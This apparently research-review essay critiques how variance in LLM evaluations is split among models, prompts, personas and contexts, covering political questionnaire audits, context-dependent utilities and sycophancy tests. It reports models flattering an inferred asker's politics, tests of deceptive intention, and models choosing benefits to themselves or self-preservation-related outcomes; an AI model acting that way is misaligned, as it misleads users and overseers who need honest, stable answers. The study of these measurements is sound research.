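The definition of the repeat term largely explains the puzzle. The term measures how much better or worse a model did overall in one run through a benchmark than in its other runs. Suppose a model solves problem 12 but not problem 13 in the first run, and the reverse in the second. Both runs have the same score, so the repeat term is zero, even though both answers changed. The analysis has no separate term for such changes, so they go into the residual.

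A rough calculation supports this reading. If luck on each item is independent, the repeat term should account for about 1/*n* of the variation within items, where *n* is the number of items in the benchmark. In the comparison of models, that variation is at most 0.6 + 0.8 + 26.7 = 28.1% of the total (the 0.8% is for the number of tokens, or pieces of text, used). With 50 to 109 items, luck alone would produce a repeat term of 0.3 to 0.6%, assuming the shares are of the total sum of squares. The observed 0.6% is at the top of this range. The small repeat effect therefore does not mean that the models answered consistently, and resampling variance probably makes up most of the residual.

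Resampling variance here comes from more than the random choice of words. Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies on three benchmarks at temperatures of zero and 0.7, and the scores varied about as much at both. They suggest that the provider's computers or randomness within the strategies may be responsible. On one benchmark, a language model graded the answers, which also adds to the residual.

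### How the task shapes the shares

The amount of averaging inside each score explains much of the difference in resampling variance. An originality score is an average over about 48 ideas, so a few lucky ones hardly change it. Fluency, the number of ideas, is a single count, and most benchmark scores record whether a single answer was right or wrong. This is probably the main reason resampling accounts for 11% of the variance in originality but 34% in fluency, although both scores come from the same answers.

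When answers are scored as right or wrong, resampling variance also depends on how hard the problems are for the models. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has no resampling variance. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has the same average score, but all the variance in its answers comes from resampling. A benchmark with many problems that the models solve only some of the time will therefore have a larger residual than one made up of very easy and very hard problems, even if the average scores are the same.

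The form of the answer limits how far models can differ on average. On a scale from 1 to 7, two models can differ by 6 points at most, and each word tends to shift all the models' ratings in a similar direction. The bottle task didn't limit the number of ideas, so the number could vary freely with each model's default length. If Haase and colleagues had asked for exactly ten ideas, the main effect of models on fluency would have nearly disappeared, along with most of the resampling variance, even with the same models.

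## Language models answering political questionnaires

The choice of prompts can change the variance shares even more than the choice of task. In two audits from 2026, researchers gave language models the same political questionnaire, 8Values. Differences between models accounted for 96 to 99% of the variance in the audit that varied the wording of a single line in the prompt, and for less than 3% in the one where the models were told to adopt political personas. The audits also tested different models, but that probably explains little of the gap.

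In 8Values, respondents rate their agreement with 70 statements, and a scoring rule turns the ratings into four scores from 0 to 100. High scores indicate support for economic equality, internationalism, liberty and social progress.

### Ten wordings of one instruction

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models with 8Values and two similar questionnaires, the Political Compass and SapplyValues. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 scored as libertarian left. To test whether wording affects the results, they gave seven models ten versions of each questionnaire. The versions differed only in the line before each statement, which asked for the model's opinion, view, verdict, thoughts and so on.

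| Questionnaire | Axis | Models | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8Values | Economic | 99% | 1% |
| 8Values | Diplomatic | 96% | 0% |
| 8Values | Government | 97% | 1% |
| 8Values | Society | 98% | 2% |
| Political Compass | Economic | 99% | 1% |
| Political Compass | Social | 98% | 1% |
| SapplyValues | Economic | 98% | 1% |
| SapplyValues | Authority | 73% | 1% |
| SapplyValues | Progressive | 97% | 1% |

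The shares are percentages of the total variance in questionnaire scores. On five of these axes, the models' share is 1 to 7 percentage points lower in the paper's main text, which does not explain the difference. Both versions support the same conclusion, except that the abstract's claim of more than 90% for models does not hold for SapplyValues authority.

Each model answered each version once, so the variance left over combines the interaction with resampling variance. With seven models and ten wordings, wording should account for about a seventh of the variance not due to models by chance alone. In the main text's figures it accounts for between 11% and 19%, so replacing "opinion" with "view" seems to have had almost no effect.

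Grok 4.1 Fast accounts for 73% of the variation between the seven models' averages on the Political Compass economic axis. It averaged +3.0, while the other six averaged between −6.3 and −2.5. Without Grok, the published averages and standard deviations still imply that differences between models account for about 97% of the variance in scores, because each model's scores hardly varied.

Other changes to the prompt matter more. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that language, instruction phrasing and answer format each add significant variance to Political Compass scores for most models. This is compatible with the tiny shares for wording in the table, because an effect can be significant within one model's scores and still be small compared with the gap between Grok and Gemini. Translating a questionnaire is also a bigger change than swapping one noun in the instructions.

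### Twelve political personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) changed the beliefs that the prompt assigned to the model. They wrote 12 personas, three levels of intensity for each of four directions: economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian. The most extreme economic-left persona, for example, regards all wealth as structural theft. They put each persona in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the 70 statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers.

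| Source | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Models | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Residual | 1.0% | 1.1% |

"Personas" includes the condition without a persona, and the residual is 100% minus the other shares. Personas also accounted for 92% of the variance on the diplomatic axis and 96% on the government axis.

The residual is small partly because each score pools answers to many statements. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) analyzed each model's political stance and included the differences between items in the total variance. The assigned persona then accounted for only 24.9% of the variance for DeepSeek-V3.1. The residual, which the paper attributes to items, made up 58 to 66% of the variance, depending on the model. Excluding it would raise the persona's share for DeepSeek to between 59% and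 73%.

The models in the persona audit differ mostly in how they respond to personas. This interaction between model and persona is three times as large as the main effect of model on the economic axis and seven times as large on the society axis. Part of it arises because personas shift some models further than others. On a plane formed by the two axes, the average shift was 33 points for Kimi K2 and 24 for DeepSeek. The models also reacted differently to extreme personas, with five of the seven giving less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle one.

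Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6 moved furthest on all four axes. Bućan and colleagues call this tendency to move a behavioral disposition, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals of models ranked next to each other overlap widely, and movement on the economic and society axes correlates at only 0.54 across the seven models, which is not statistically significant.

Bućan and colleagues concede that the personas' share of the variance is large partly because they chose personas to span the political space. They argue that the low share for models is a real finding, since a model with rigid guardrails would have raised it. This is only partly right, because a rigid model does not always raise the models' share. If one model scores 90 under a left-wing persona and 10 under a right-wing one, and a rigid model scores 50 under both, their averages are equal and the whole difference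 between them counts as interaction between model and persona.

### Widening the range of prompts

As in Golding's example with persons and situations, the models' share of the variance can be small just because the prompts vary a lot. In this invented example, only the prompts change. The variance component for models is always 4, and those for the interaction and the residual are always 0.5 each.

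| Prompt component | Total variance | Models' share | Prompts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 67% | 17% |
| 10 | 15 | 27% | 67% |
| 100 | 105 | 4% | 95% |

Multiplying the prompt component by ten cuts the models' share of the variance from 67% to 27%, and multiplying it by ten again cuts their share to 4%, although the models themselves haven't changed. The generalizability coefficient for one answer to one prompt is 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.80 in every row, so a tester could rank the models equally well with any of the three sets of prompts.

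In *Stable Personas* (2026), several models played personas of different intensity. The choice of model accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in observers' ratings, but with the same moderate persona, Claude averaged 10.0 and GPT 5.1 averaged 18.6. The choice of model would therefore matter to anyone who needed the persona to come across at a particular strength.

In the persona audit, unlike in the invented example, the interaction grew along with the range of prompts. If we treat the personas as random and convert the published shares into variance components, the generalizability coefficient for one persona and one run is about 0.15 on the economic axis and 0.04 on the society axis. By comparison, the coefficient for one wording in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues is about 0.98 on the 8Values economic axis. The personas increased the total variance and also changed the order of the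 models, so a ranking under one persona is a poor guide to the ranking under another.

### Five models crossed with five personas

The model accounts for more of the variance when personas are milder. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge which of two answers better fitted a list of criteria for kindness. An algorithm combined the judgments into a trust score for each participant, giving more weight to judges with high scores. One experiment had 25 participants, made by giving each of five models a neutral, a utilitarian, a Taoist, an empathetic and a corporate persona in turn. They attributed 79% of the variance in trust scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and took the 21% as a sign that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

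The calculation splits the variance into only two parts:

> total variance = variance of the models' averages + average variance within each model

The second part, which the paper credits to personas, contains everything that makes one model's five scores differ. It includes the interaction and any noise as well as the main effect of personas. Suppose the true split is 50% for personas, 21% for models and 29% for interaction and noise. Personas would then appear to account for 79%. If Chang and colleagues had started from the personas' averages instead, the same data would have given 50% to personas and 50% to models.

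A two-way analysis of the 25 scores would isolate the main effect of personas, but it couldn't separate the interaction from noise because each cell has only one score. The researchers could separate the two without new data by randomly splitting the many judgments behind each trust score into two halves, which would give two scores per cell. They did something similar with a larger group of 37 models to see how much the scores depended on the number of judgments.

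Idiosyncratic reactions to the personas would also make the models' averages differ somewhat. Whether the 21% is evidence of a persistent disposition therefore depends on how the other 79% divides between the main effect of personas and the interaction between model and persona, and that split is missing. By the usual test, the 21% is significant only if the main effect of personas accounts for more than about 51% of the total variance. It may well do so, but the combined figure of 79% is not enough to show it.

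### Unimportant models or extreme personas

One of two reasonable readings of the persona audit is that differences between models hardly matter, because whoever writes the system prompt decides a model's politics. There is good evidence for this. Under the most extreme authoritarian persona, all seven models crossed from the liberty half of the government axis to the authority half, and their average fell from about 56 to about 6. Refusals were also rare. In a follow-up test that explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse, 1.2% of its answers were refusals. A developer who wants a chatbot with a particular ideology could probably get one from any of these seven companies.

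The other reading is that the personas were so extreme that no other effect could have shown up. The objection to hand-picked situations applies here too, and most developers presumably have no reason to tell a model that order is sacred. Bućan and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a persona without political content, the Reflective Inquirer, whose description was about as long as those of the extreme personas. It moved DeepSeek by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the extreme ones.

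The choice between these readings depends mostly on how common political personas are in the use that someone has in mind. In the audit of 26 models, average scores on the 8Values economic axis ranged from 48 for Grok 4 to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Suppose a political persona moves any model 30 points, to the left or right equally often. Leaving out the interaction and the residual, the shares would be:

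| Conversations with a political persona | Variance from personas | Variance from models | Models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 900 | 41 | 4% |
| 1 in 22 | 41 | 41 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 41 | 82% |

The top row is a fair description for a company that sells customized political chatbots, where the choice of model matters little. The bottom row is probably closer for people who use a chatbot without a political persona, and the 28-point gap between two models is substantial for them. Neither audit measured how often people use political personas, so neither can show the models' share of the variance in ordinary use.

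### The inferred auditor

Even without a persona, a questionnaire contains clues about who is asking, so it is not a neutral test of a model's own politics. Sakhawat and colleagues' prompt even stated that the survey was for academic research. That sentence stayed the same in all ten wordings, so they could not tell from the audit how much the models' scores depended on it.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied the asker's stated political identity. Sycophancy here means adapting an answer to what the asker seems to want. The researchers gave six models questions from the Political Compass and from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. In some conditions, one sentence before the question identified the asker as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. For the 500 Pew questions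 that divided the two parties most, the researchers compared each model's answers with those of Democratic and Republican respondents. In a follow-up on 30 of these questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions answered more like Democrats | Models name the Democratic answer as the wanted one |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
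| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column gives the range over the six models, and the last column is an average. The conservative cue moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by distance from the answers of each party's supporters. Some of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, since models that already answer like Democrats have little room to move left. The persona audit has a similar pattern. Right-wing and authoritarian personas moved the models further because all the models started on the progressive side and most started on the economic left.

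The differences between models also depended on the asker. On the Political Compass items, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 averaged −1.26 and GPT-4o −1.12 with no stated asker. With a conservative asker, DeepSeek-R1 averaged +0.73 and GPT-4o −0.50. An auditor who tested the models only without a stated asker would find them almost equally left-wing and miss a difference of more than a point in their answers to conservatives.

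Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the left-wing scores in standard audits partly reflect the models' guesses about who is asking. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic. Adding a sentence that identified the asker as a university researcher studying AI hardly changed the answers. This would happen if the models had already assumed such an asker, but also if academic askers had no influence on the answers. In addition, a model might name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants simply because it considers that answer correct.

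The researchers also considered whether the models had treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They argue that this is not the whole explanation because the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (correlation 0.80). That correlation does not rule it out, because the models that started furthest left would also have moved furthest if all six had followed such an instruction and ended up in about the same place.

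The evidence that a bare questionnaire is itself a situation is much stronger than the evidence that it causes the models' left-wing answers. In a further test on the 30 most partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student with civics homework or a retiree. The models' average distance from Democratic respondents changed by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. A standard audit may therefore be a fair guide to how a model answers a retiree who does not mention politics, but a poor guide to how it answers one who mentions voting Republican.

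## Language models' preferences across deployment contexts

If a bare questionnaire is already a situation, a model's answers to it may not carry over to the tasks people use the model for. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this for preferences by giving language models the same choices in different deployment contexts. A deployment context is the larger task in which a model makes a choice, such as writing a news article or a school essay. They were mainly challenging the claim that each model has one coherent set of values.

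### The claim of model-level utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, based that claim on 23 models that chose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers usually asked each question ten times in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

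> P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If two outcomes are 2 units apart and each has a variance of 2, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Such utilities can fit well only if the choices rarely form cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models, including some disturbing values. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

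They also tested whether the utilities changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalization and spelling, rephrased the question, renamed the options or placed the question after long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from these versions correlated strongly. Changing the temperature also had little effect (correlations above 0.99). But none of these changes gave the model a task to which its choice was relevant. A log about a plotting library, for example, has nothing to do with whether to save a child, so a model can ignore it.

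### One question in two contexts

Trhlik and colleagues used five models, namely Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contexts were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script and a neutral condition without a writing task. One line before the question names the task, and another line after it tells the model to carry out the task and choose. The model can then write up to 768 tokens before it commits to an answer. In a paraphrased version of the prompts, a question looks roughly like this in two of the contexts:

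| | News article | Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Line before | "You are producing a news article." | "You are composing a reddit post." |
| Question | Which country has cooler people, Brazil or Switzerland? | Which country has cooler people, Brazil or Switzerland? |
| Line after | "Produce a news article and state which country you prefer." | The same request, but for a Reddit post that argues for the choice |

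The first experiment compared all 105 pairs of 15 countries on four subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes, and two objective ones (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). The second experiment covered all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues. The design was fully crossed, and with repeats in both orders, each model made 248,500 choices, or over 1.2 million for all five.

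Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks because, unlike personas, these tasks don't tell the model whom to act as. But, as they note, a vlog script still makes the model speak as the user who will deliver it, so "which country you prefer" could mean the vlogger's preference. Outcomes like "You owe someone $100" are even more ambiguous, since a model writing a Reddit post may take the debt to be the poster's.

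They concede that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects, but argue that its choices depend on context either way. That argument is enough for predicting the choices, but it doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues, because a model with fixed values could still write as someone else would.

### Context, wording and temperature

For each question about countries, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether switching between two contexts changed the model's choices. They left out choices that flipped when the two countries swapped positions. Of 300 comparisons (five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts), 37% were significant. They then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased prompts and at lower temperatures.

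| What changed | Significant comparisons for Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

At the usual threshold, about 5% of comparisons come out significant by chance, so the temperature result is what we would expect if temperature made no difference. The wording result could also be luck, because even if wording had no effect, three or more of 30 independent comparisons would be significant about one time in five.

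Counts of significant tests are a poor measure of effect size, because with enough repeats even a tiny difference becomes significant. The country rankings are more informative. On subjective questions, they correlate at about 0.98 between the two wordings and 0.92 between contexts. The gap between a rank correlation and 1 is proportional to the average squared change in rank, so that change was about a quarter as large for the paraphrase as for a change of context. By this measure, wording matters less than context, but its effect isn't negligible.

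The paraphrase was also very mild, mostly replacing one verb with another, such as "writing" with "composing". This is much like the switch from "opinion" to "view" in the audit of political questionnaires. A change in the prompt's length or tone would presumably have affected the rankings more. The abstract compares context with wording and temperature "across five LLMs", but the wording and temperature controls covered only one model and only the questions about countries.

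The effect of context itself replicated well on that model. Of the 60 comparisons between contexts, 31 were significant with the paraphrased prompts, and between 25 and 31 were significant at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. The number rose to 41 when the model had to answer without writing anything first.

Part of the effect was the same for every model. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues found that ChatGPT favors the Global North, and Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the difference in average rank between northern and southern countries. Each of the five models had a stronger northern bias than its own average in the neutral condition and a weaker one in the vlog. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap on subjective questions was 2.7 places in the neutral condition and 0.7 in the vlog. On objective questions it was 7.5 places, the largest possible, in every context.

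If all models shift by the same amount, an auditor who used only the neutral condition would overstate every model's average bias toward the north but still rank the models correctly. Trhlik and colleagues don't report how much of the shift was common to all models and how much was specific to each.

### A stable order with unstable exchange rates

For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues estimated utilities separately in each context and set the outcome "No change" to zero. They report three main results:

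- The rankings of the 50 outcomes correlate at 0.96 on average between contexts.
- On average, 60.8% of outcomes change rank significantly between at least two contexts.
- For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities is 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

All three results can be true, although the first seems to contradict the other two. The outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and no writing task is likely to reverse the order of those two. A change of context moved outcomes by about 2.5 places, whereas randomly reshuffling all 50 would move each by about 17 on average.

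A move of 2.5 places is still enough to reorder outcomes of similar value, and many of the 50 outcomes are similar. Fourteen are a prevented death or an added year of healthy life in one of seven world regions. Among these 14, the correlation between a model's two most different contexts averages only 0.71. The 60.8% figure is also based on ten chances for each outcome to change, one for each pair of contexts. In a single comparison, only 21.9% of outcomes changed significantly.

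Exchange rates can shift even if the order stays exactly the same, as in this invented example.

| | Neutral | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of curing a disease | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Utility of receiving $100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of no change | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of the first two | 6 | 15 |

The ranks correlate perfectly, yet the ratio is 2.5 times as large in the Reddit context because a small utility became slightly smaller. Ratios also depend on the zero point. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, and a Reddit post makes "No change" less attractive by 1 unit. With "No change" still set to zero, the utilities become 4 and 2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2 even though the model's choices between the two outcomes stay the same. This may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavored "No change" in the Reddit context. For 5% of its pairs, the ratio shifted more than 155-fold.

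Some of the 2.47 must also be noise, because the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if they all came from the same context. There was no same-context baseline for the utilities. When Qwen had to answer without writing first, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Writing before answering may amplify the context's effect, or it may just make the choices less predictable.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculated their exchange rates differently. They asked how many lives in one country are worth as much as one life in another, using utilities that grow with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose *N* American lives have a utility of 1 + ln *N* and one Japanese life has a utility of 3.3. Ten American lives are then worth one Japanese life, although one Japanese life has only 3.3 times the utility of one American life. If the utility of the Japanese life rose by 0.7,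 the exchange rate would double to about 20, but the ratio of utilities would rise only to 4. The rates that made headlines could therefore be even more sensitive to context than we would infer from the 2.47, but the experiment couldn't show this because it didn't vary the number of lives.

The number of significant changes also gives a misleading picture of which models depend most on context.

| Model | Average change in rank | Outcomes changing significantly per comparison | Median shift in ratio |
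|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 places | 12% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 places | 17% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.0 places | 29% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 places | 18% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 places | 33% | 3.68 |

Outcomes moved about as far in Llama-3.1-8B's rankings as in Claude's, although Trhlik and colleagues call Claude the most context-sensitive model and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Fewer of Llama's changes were statistically significant, probably because its choices were noisier.

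### What each side can keep

Differences between contexts don't undermine the broad order of preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. Testing one of these models in any of the five contexts would probably show whether it ranks saving a life above receiving money. Their finding that choices are coherent also holds, because a model could make transitive choices in every context and still have different utilities in each. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to economically irrelevant features.

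Trhlik and colleagues have good reason to doubt the more alarming conclusions, which depend on exchange rates and on comparisons between outcomes of similar value. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three contexts. A safety report based on the school essay would give a very different impression from one based on the neutral condition.

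The evidence on self-preservation is weaker. The paper lists it among the least stable domains, but it contains only four outcomes, and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every context. Claude's lowest correlation in this domain, 0.80, corresponds to a single swap of two neighboring outcomes.

Forcing a choice may create some of the unstable rankings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries with and without a neutral option, and a hierarchy like the one in *Utility Engineering* appeared when the model had to choose. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes express indifference by always picking "A" or always picking "B". They average over both orders of the options, which turns such cases into ties. But if a model is nearly indifferent between a life in Europe and a life in South Asia, a weak cue from the writing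 task could determine its choice.

Models mostly share the broad order of preferences that survives a change of context. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more similar as the models become more capable. The correlation of 0.96 therefore largely reflects the main effect of outcomes, and we can't infer from it whether what is distinctive about Claude's values in a news article persists in a vlog. To find out, a researcher could take each outcome's average utility across all models in each context, subtract it from each model's own utility, and correlate the remainders between contexts. Shoda, Mischel and Wright did something close to this with the profiles of children at camp. Trhlik and colleagues have released their choices and fitted utilities, so the analysis is possible, although an average over five models would be rough.

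A single ranking may be too simple to describe a model's preferences even within one context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, and its prompts differed only in wording and option order.

### Emotion and personality in free text

Trhlik and colleagues also looked at what models write when they don't have to choose. Nine models wrote five texts per topic on 100 topics in each of the five contexts, for a total of 500 texts per combination of model and context. Automated classifiers scored every text on 11 traits, made up of six emotions, such as anger and joy, and the Big Five personality traits.

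The researchers ranked the nine models on each trait in each context and measured the agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if they are identical. W averaged 0.66 across the traits, which is weaker agreement than it may seem because five unrelated rankings would average 0.2 rather than 0. A W of 0.66 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts. The vlog was the main outlier, with an average correlation of 0.36 with the other contexts.

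They also split the variance of each trait's 45 averages, one for each of the nine models in each of the five contexts. The table shows the results averaged over all traits, followed by those for three individual traits.

| Trait | Models | Contexts | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 traits | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% |
| Anger | 46% | 14% | 41% |
| Fear | 9% | 72% | 20% |

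The interaction averages 19.8%, which includes any noise that remains after averaging. The rankings change because the interaction is half the size of the main effect of models, and twice its size for fear.

These shares leave out nearly all the variation between individual texts. In this invented example, texts by the same model in the same context vary a lot, partly because they cover different topics.

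| Source | Variance component | Share for single texts | Share for averages of 500 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.4 | 4% | 39% |
| Contexts | 0.4 | 4% | 39% |
| Interaction | 0.2 | 2% | 20% |
| Residual | 9.0 | 90% | 2% |

Averaging divides the residual by 500 and doesn't change the other components, so the interaction's share rises from 2% to 19.8%. We therefore can't compare that share with the 12.1% that Haase and colleagues found for the originality of single answers. In their data, it matters little whether the total is the variance of single answers or of averages, because a model's answers to the same prompt had similar originality scores. Single essays on topics from physics to sports presumably differ much more.

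Differences between models can also account for a large share of the variance and still be too small to matter. The median distance between a model's average and the score of a set of reference texts by GPT-5.2 was 0.3 percentage points, and two models within that distance of the reference can be at most 0.6 points apart. For conscientiousness, differences between models accounted for 50% of the variance, but all 45 averages lay within 0.2 points of one another. Three different models came first, depending on the context, but a reader of the essays would be unlikely to notice which one did.

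Trhlik and colleagues sensibly conclude that rankings of models on such traits are noisier than they look, and that the models don't behave very differently from one context to another. But a small difference in averages can hide rare extremes. If 3 texts in 1,000 were furious and the rest perfectly calm, the people who received those three would probably notice the anger, even though the average for anger would be only 0.3 points.

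### Who asks, and how

Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview as early evidence that language models' preferences shift with who asks and how. The card supports this, but it shows more stability than the citation suggests.

One test asked models to choose between a change that would benefit the model itself, such as a say in its own training, and a mildly helpful act, such as saving a user a few hours. The neutral version simply asked which the model would prefer. The second version began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and the third added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the benefit to itself. (One sentence in the card appears to swap the 83% and the 91%, but an earlier passage gives 83% for the welfare team.)

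| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

Mentioning the welfare team raised the rate for Mythos Preview by 24 points. But when Anthropic asked the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders, the model departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. As in the experiment with countries, rewording the question mattered less than changing the circumstances under which the model answered.

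The order of the models is the same in every column, so any of the three versions of the question would do for ranking them. But Mythos Preview chooses its own welfare 83% of the time in only one version. Models account for about 48% of the variance in these nine percentages, versions of the question for 45%, and the interaction for 8%. The interaction arises mainly because mentioning the welfare team shifted Opus 4.6 by 33 points and Sonnet 4.6 by only 5. Mentioning the team hints at the answer the asker hopes for, so the shift could be sycophancy of the kind that Törnberg and Schimmel found with political questions.

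The card also reports how Mythos Preview ranked 3,600 tasks. Rankings under most alternative versions of the question correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 with one another. The exception, a version about which task would be most helpful, had a correlation of 0.48. This lower correlation is weak evidence of instability, because the most helpful task is not necessarily the one a model prefers.

Eleos AI Research, which independently assessed Mythos Preview, found that the model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but that among harmless tasks, these statements only weakly predicted which ones it chose to perform. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

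*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap. Utilities fitted to models' choices predicted other choices of the same kind with more than 85% accuracy. The researchers then had models write for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won, and compared the texts written for high- and low-utility outcomes. As the title indicates, the preferences did not reliably work as incentives. A utility that accurately predicts a model's next forced choice can therefore be a poor predictor of how hard the model works for the outcome it chose.

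## Tests of sycophancy, honesty and moral judgment in language models

Descriptions such as "sycophantic" and "deceptive" usually come from alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to flatter, lie or cause harm and count how often it takes them. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, reports that some models consistently favor concealment and others fabrication, and concludes that deceptive intention appears to be "a consistent, internal property of a given model". That conclusion requires evidence that the differences between models persist across different kinds of prompts.

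No published study of sycophancy, deception or moral judgment appears to have both collected repeated answers in a crossed design and estimated the interaction separately. A few collected suitable data but used them for other purposes. Others lacked repeated answers or did not estimate the interaction.

### Sycophancy under different framings

Participants in an AI safety training program came fairly close in a five-day project in July 2026. They tested 14 models with two base prompts for honesty, two for attempts to persuade and three for sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the prompts, ranging from typos to changes of tone. Each model answered every base prompt 20 times and every variation 4 times.

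Most variations had no consistent effect across models or tests. The clearest exception was presenting the question as hypothetical, which raised sycophancy scores, mainly in less capable models. But on the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the same prompt did.

This combination suggests an interaction between model and wording, which can produce large changes that mostly cancel out across models. A variation that made all the models more sycophantic would have raised their average score, and if wording had made no difference, the changes would have been no larger than those between repeats.

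Some of the changes may still be noise. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that the variance of cell averages includes the resampling variance divided by the number of answers per cell. If a model lies half the time, its lying rate has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over 4 answers and 11 points over 20. Comparing the changes with repeats is therefore fair only if the repeats are also averaged in groups of four. The effect may have been clearest in the sycophancy test because that test used graded scores instead of yes or no.

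Even if the changes are real, three base prompts are too few to show that the model reacts to emotional tone in general. Suppose a model has no general reaction to an emotional tone, but reacts to each particular text in its own way, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average reaction over three emotional prompts would have a standard deviation of 12 points, which would look like an interaction between model and tone no matter how many times the model answered. With 100 base prompts, the standard deviation would fall to 2 points.

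Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, tested nine open-weight models on thousands of base prompts, which included requests for advice, posts from people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements with unsupported assumptions. Each prompt had eight versions. One was neutral, six began with a line expressing something like confidence, distress or a wish for reassurance, and one asked for an independent judgment. Each model apparently answered each version only once. Distress and requests for reassurance often increased sycophancy, and asking for an independent judgment tended to reduce it, so framing has at least some main effect.

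Huang and colleagues also gave each model a sensitivity score. They labeled each answer 1 if it was sycophantic and 0 if not, then averaged the differences between all pairs of versions. A model that is sycophantic in four of the eight versions scores 0.57, the maximum. But a model with a 50% chance of giving a sycophantic answer, whatever the framing, would average 0.50. With only one answer per version, we can't tell whether a high score reflects sensitivity to framing or resampling variance.

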